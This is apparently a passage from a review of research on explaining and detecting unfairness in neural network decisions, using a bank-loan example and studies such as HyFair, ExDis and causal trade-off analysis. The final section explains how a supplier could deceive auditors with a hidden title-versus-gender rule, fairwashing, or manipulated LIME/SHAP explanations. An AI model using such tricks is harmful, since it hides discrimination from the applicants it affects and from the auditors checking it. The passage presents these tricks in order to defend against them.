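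In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these cases less fair than the others, and explanations about the particular defendant made the difference larger. The flip-test explanation exposed the problem most clearly, but only to people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants considered it fair or were neutral, and did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. The evidence for the flip-test explanation's advantage is weaker than the rest, because the advantage became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' views about using race to the analysis.

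Two people can understand the same attribution and still disagree about whether it describes a fault. A developer who reports that changing gender flips a quarter of the bank's decisions may also need to explain why that is wrong.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies in which 818 non-experts looked at visual explanations of loan decisions. The better people understood a biased model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. Displays that explicitly stated the size of each input's influence helped them understand the model and detect bias. These results are encouraging for attributions to inputs, since distrust was the right response to a biased model.

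However, people can recognise who is worst off without much understanding. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a fairness dashboard for an algorithm that matched people with vacancies. It displayed four measures, including the flip rate. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. The time they spent on the task predicted success, but their scores on a test of understanding did not. The median score on that test was 43%, even after they had used the dashboard. Participants' perceived understanding correlated more strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

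One page of the dashboard showed a causal graph meant for tracing a bias to other attributes. Only ten participants used it for the tracing task. Seven participants called it the most helpful page, but only two of them had used it for that task. This is weak evidence against causal explanations, because the lines in the "causal" graph showed the strength of correlations.

Specialists can get confused too. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio as a group's rate of suggested vacancies divided by the most privileged group's rate. A high ratio is therefore a sign of fairness, yet they warn that some people might mistakenly read it that way.

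Explanations may improve people's decisions without making them more critical of the AI's advice. In a study of parole decisions with 48 participants, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people decided more fairly when they saw a visual explanation of the AI's bias than when they got advice without an explanation or no advice at all. But the explanations didn't significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily, and they made the system harder to use.

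These participants were not developers, who might do better. But Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners trusted visual explanations too much and dismissed suspicious results. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and Tjaden (2025) asked 194 developers to write explanations for people using a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. Many of the explanations were technically flawed or suited to other developers rather than to the tool's users. Writing for a clinic differs from reading a report about a network, but the result suggests that technical training alone doesn't make someone good with explanations.

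None of these studies showed participants neuron attributions, and no known study has tested them with developers. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give several groups of developers the same unfair network and the same flip-test results. One group would also get a ranking of neurons by attribution, and another would get an equally convincing random ranking. The researchers could then compare how well each group predicted the effects of a change to the network, and how fair and accurate each group's repaired networks were on new applicants.

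### Describing who is affected

An explanation can also describe the circumstances in which a network discriminates, using the entries on the form. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, do this with a tool called HyFair. Like DICE, it counts how many clearly different outputs a network gives when only a person's protected attributes change. It then looks for conditions that make this number high:

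1. Find a record with as many distinct outputs as possible.
2. Generate 5,000 similar records and count the distinct outputs for each.
3. Label the top 5% as severe, and train a decision tree to separate them from the rest. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the unprotected entries.
4. Turn each path through the tree that ends in a severe group into a rule. Generate records that break the rule, and keep it only if they have far fewer distinct outputs.

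For the bank's score, the rule would be "from the rich neighbourhood", because gender changes the score only there. For the loan decision, it would be "younger and from the rich neighbourhood". A loan manager could understand either rule without knowing about the network's neurons.

In one census network, HyFair found a rule covering people who were not married to a civilian spouse, worked about 40 to 64 hours a week and had capital gains of at most $11,000, with further conditions on employer and country of origin. Records that met the rules for this network averaged 11.7 distinct outputs, compared with 2.5 for records that did not.

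Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with LIME, a popular tool for explaining single predictions. They judged each explanation by how much the number of distinct outputs fell when they changed the entries it mentioned. HyFair did better in 14 of 18 networks. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they changed LIME's entries one at a time, while a record that breaks a HyFair rule can differ in several entries at once. LIME's designers also didn't intend it to explain groups of records.

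The rules can serve as guardrails, which stop the network from deciding cases that match them. In one census network, this reduced the number of discriminatory records a search found from 1,662 to 7, but in another the number rose from 1,927 to 2,316. Retraining the networks on discriminatory records was less reliable and often increased the largest number of distinct outputs for a single person.

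Guardrails also pass decisions to someone else. At the bank, a guardrail for younger people from the rich neighbourhood would send a quarter of all applicants to a loan officer, who might also favour men.

A rule that describes where discrimination occurs may not identify its cause. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees may not show causal relationships. An entry can appear in a rule because it is correlated with something that matters. The fourth step tests the rule as a whole rather than each condition.

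*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents a tool called ExDis. It searches a dataset for large groups in which a disparity is especially strong or reversed, then looks for causes by finding factors that affect the two sides differently. In one example, 78% of manual workers had health insurance, compared with 91% of people in all occupations. Among people born abroad, the figures were 65% and 84%. Within that group, earning between $25,000 and $55,000 slightly raised manual workers' chance of being insured but slightly lowered the chance across all occupations.

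ExDis analyses data rather than networks, but a developer could give it a table of applicants with the network's decisions as the outcome. The developer would also have to supply a causal graph of the inputs, so the quality of the explanation would depend on their knowledge of how those inputs are related.

### Explaining a trade-off

Developers often want to know why a fairness remedy improved one measure and made another worse. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, treat data preparation, training and testing as one causal system. They applied 12 remedies at different strengths to census, COMPAS and German Credit data, trained networks with five hidden layers, and recorded accuracy, several kinds of fairness, and resistance to attacks. An algorithm inferred a causal graph with 46 variables for each combination of dataset and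 protected attribute.

A remedy creates a trade-off, by their definition, if its average causal effect improves one measure and worsens another. The method is then used to find variables that could explain the trade-off. A variable counts as a cause if the change that the remedy makes in it also improves one measure and worsens the other.

For sex in the census data, eight of the 12 remedies showed a trade-off between accuracy and the group gap. On COMPAS, most trade-offs with accuracy involved a different fairness measure, so a developer who watched only the group gap could miss them. In 107 of the 158 times a fairness measure was among the causes, it was calculated on the training data. Ji and colleagues therefore advise developers to pay closer attention to fairness during training.

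It is less clear what it means to call a fairness measure a cause. Developers can't set a trained network's fairness directly. They have to change the data, the training or the decisions, and two changes that produce the same fairness score may affect accuracy differently. Weinberger raises the same difficulty about race, since too many different experiments could count as changing it.

The six graphs also varied a lot. They had 138 connections on average, but only 14 appeared in all six. Ji and colleagues asked six doctoral students with experience in fairness or machine learning to check parts of the graphs, and the students rejected between 2% and 10% of the connections. Reviewing connections an algorithm has already drawn is easier than proposing them, so the students may have accepted some they would never have suggested.

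The method's practical results are more persuasive than its graphs. For age in the German Credit data, it selected a combination of two remedies, each at partial strength, which raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and reduced the gap between groups from 9.2 points to 3.7. The remedy selected by Zhang and Sun's method reduced the gap by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. For sex in the census data, the new method reduced a 17.3-point gap by 17.2 points, compared with 6.1 points for Zhang and Sun's.

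Part of the advantage comes from the ability to combine remedies, whereas Zhang and Sun's method picks only one. This comparison may also underrate their method, because the remedy it picked in their own census experiment removed almost the whole gap.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

Developers who examine their own network have little reason to deceive themselves. Deception is a greater risk when a supplier sells a network to a bank or has to satisfy an auditor.

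Suppose the bank's form also asks for a title, Mr or Ms, which always agrees with the gender entry on real forms. The supplier adds a rule that if the two disagree, the network ignores both and approves anyone from the rich neighbourhood. No real applicant's decision changes, but an auditor who changes only the gender entry triggers the rule on every form. The decision then changes only for younger women from the rich neighbourhood, so the auditor measures a flip rate of 5% instead of 25%. If the auditor also changes the title, the measured rate returns to 25%.

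Popular tools for attributing decisions to inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, can be manipulated in similar ways because they also run a model on altered records. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that researchers have made both tools give innocent-looking explanations of discriminatory models. It also describes "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors a stand-in model that looks fair.

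Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods that explain a finished model from the outside cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. This seems right, but such methods can still find unfairness. To find it, the auditor in the example only needs to know that titles correlate with gender.

Presentation can mislead people even when the numbers are accurate. Kaufman and colleagues changed a display so that people noticed less bias, which raised their trust even though the model was no fairer. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 when they reduced the model's actual bias.

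A developer with access to the network's internals could get around the trick with titles by patching h1 between a man's form and a woman's form, each with a matching title. The supplier's rule would then never apply. But a supplier who expected this test could prepare for it, for example by splitting h1 into several duplicate neurons so that no single one seems to matter.

Recording scores as well as decisions would expose simple duplicates, but a supplier could probably find a less obvious disguise. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether experiments inside a network resist deliberate deception, so a buyer who has the weights should still run flip tests on realistic forms and compare approval rates among real applicants.
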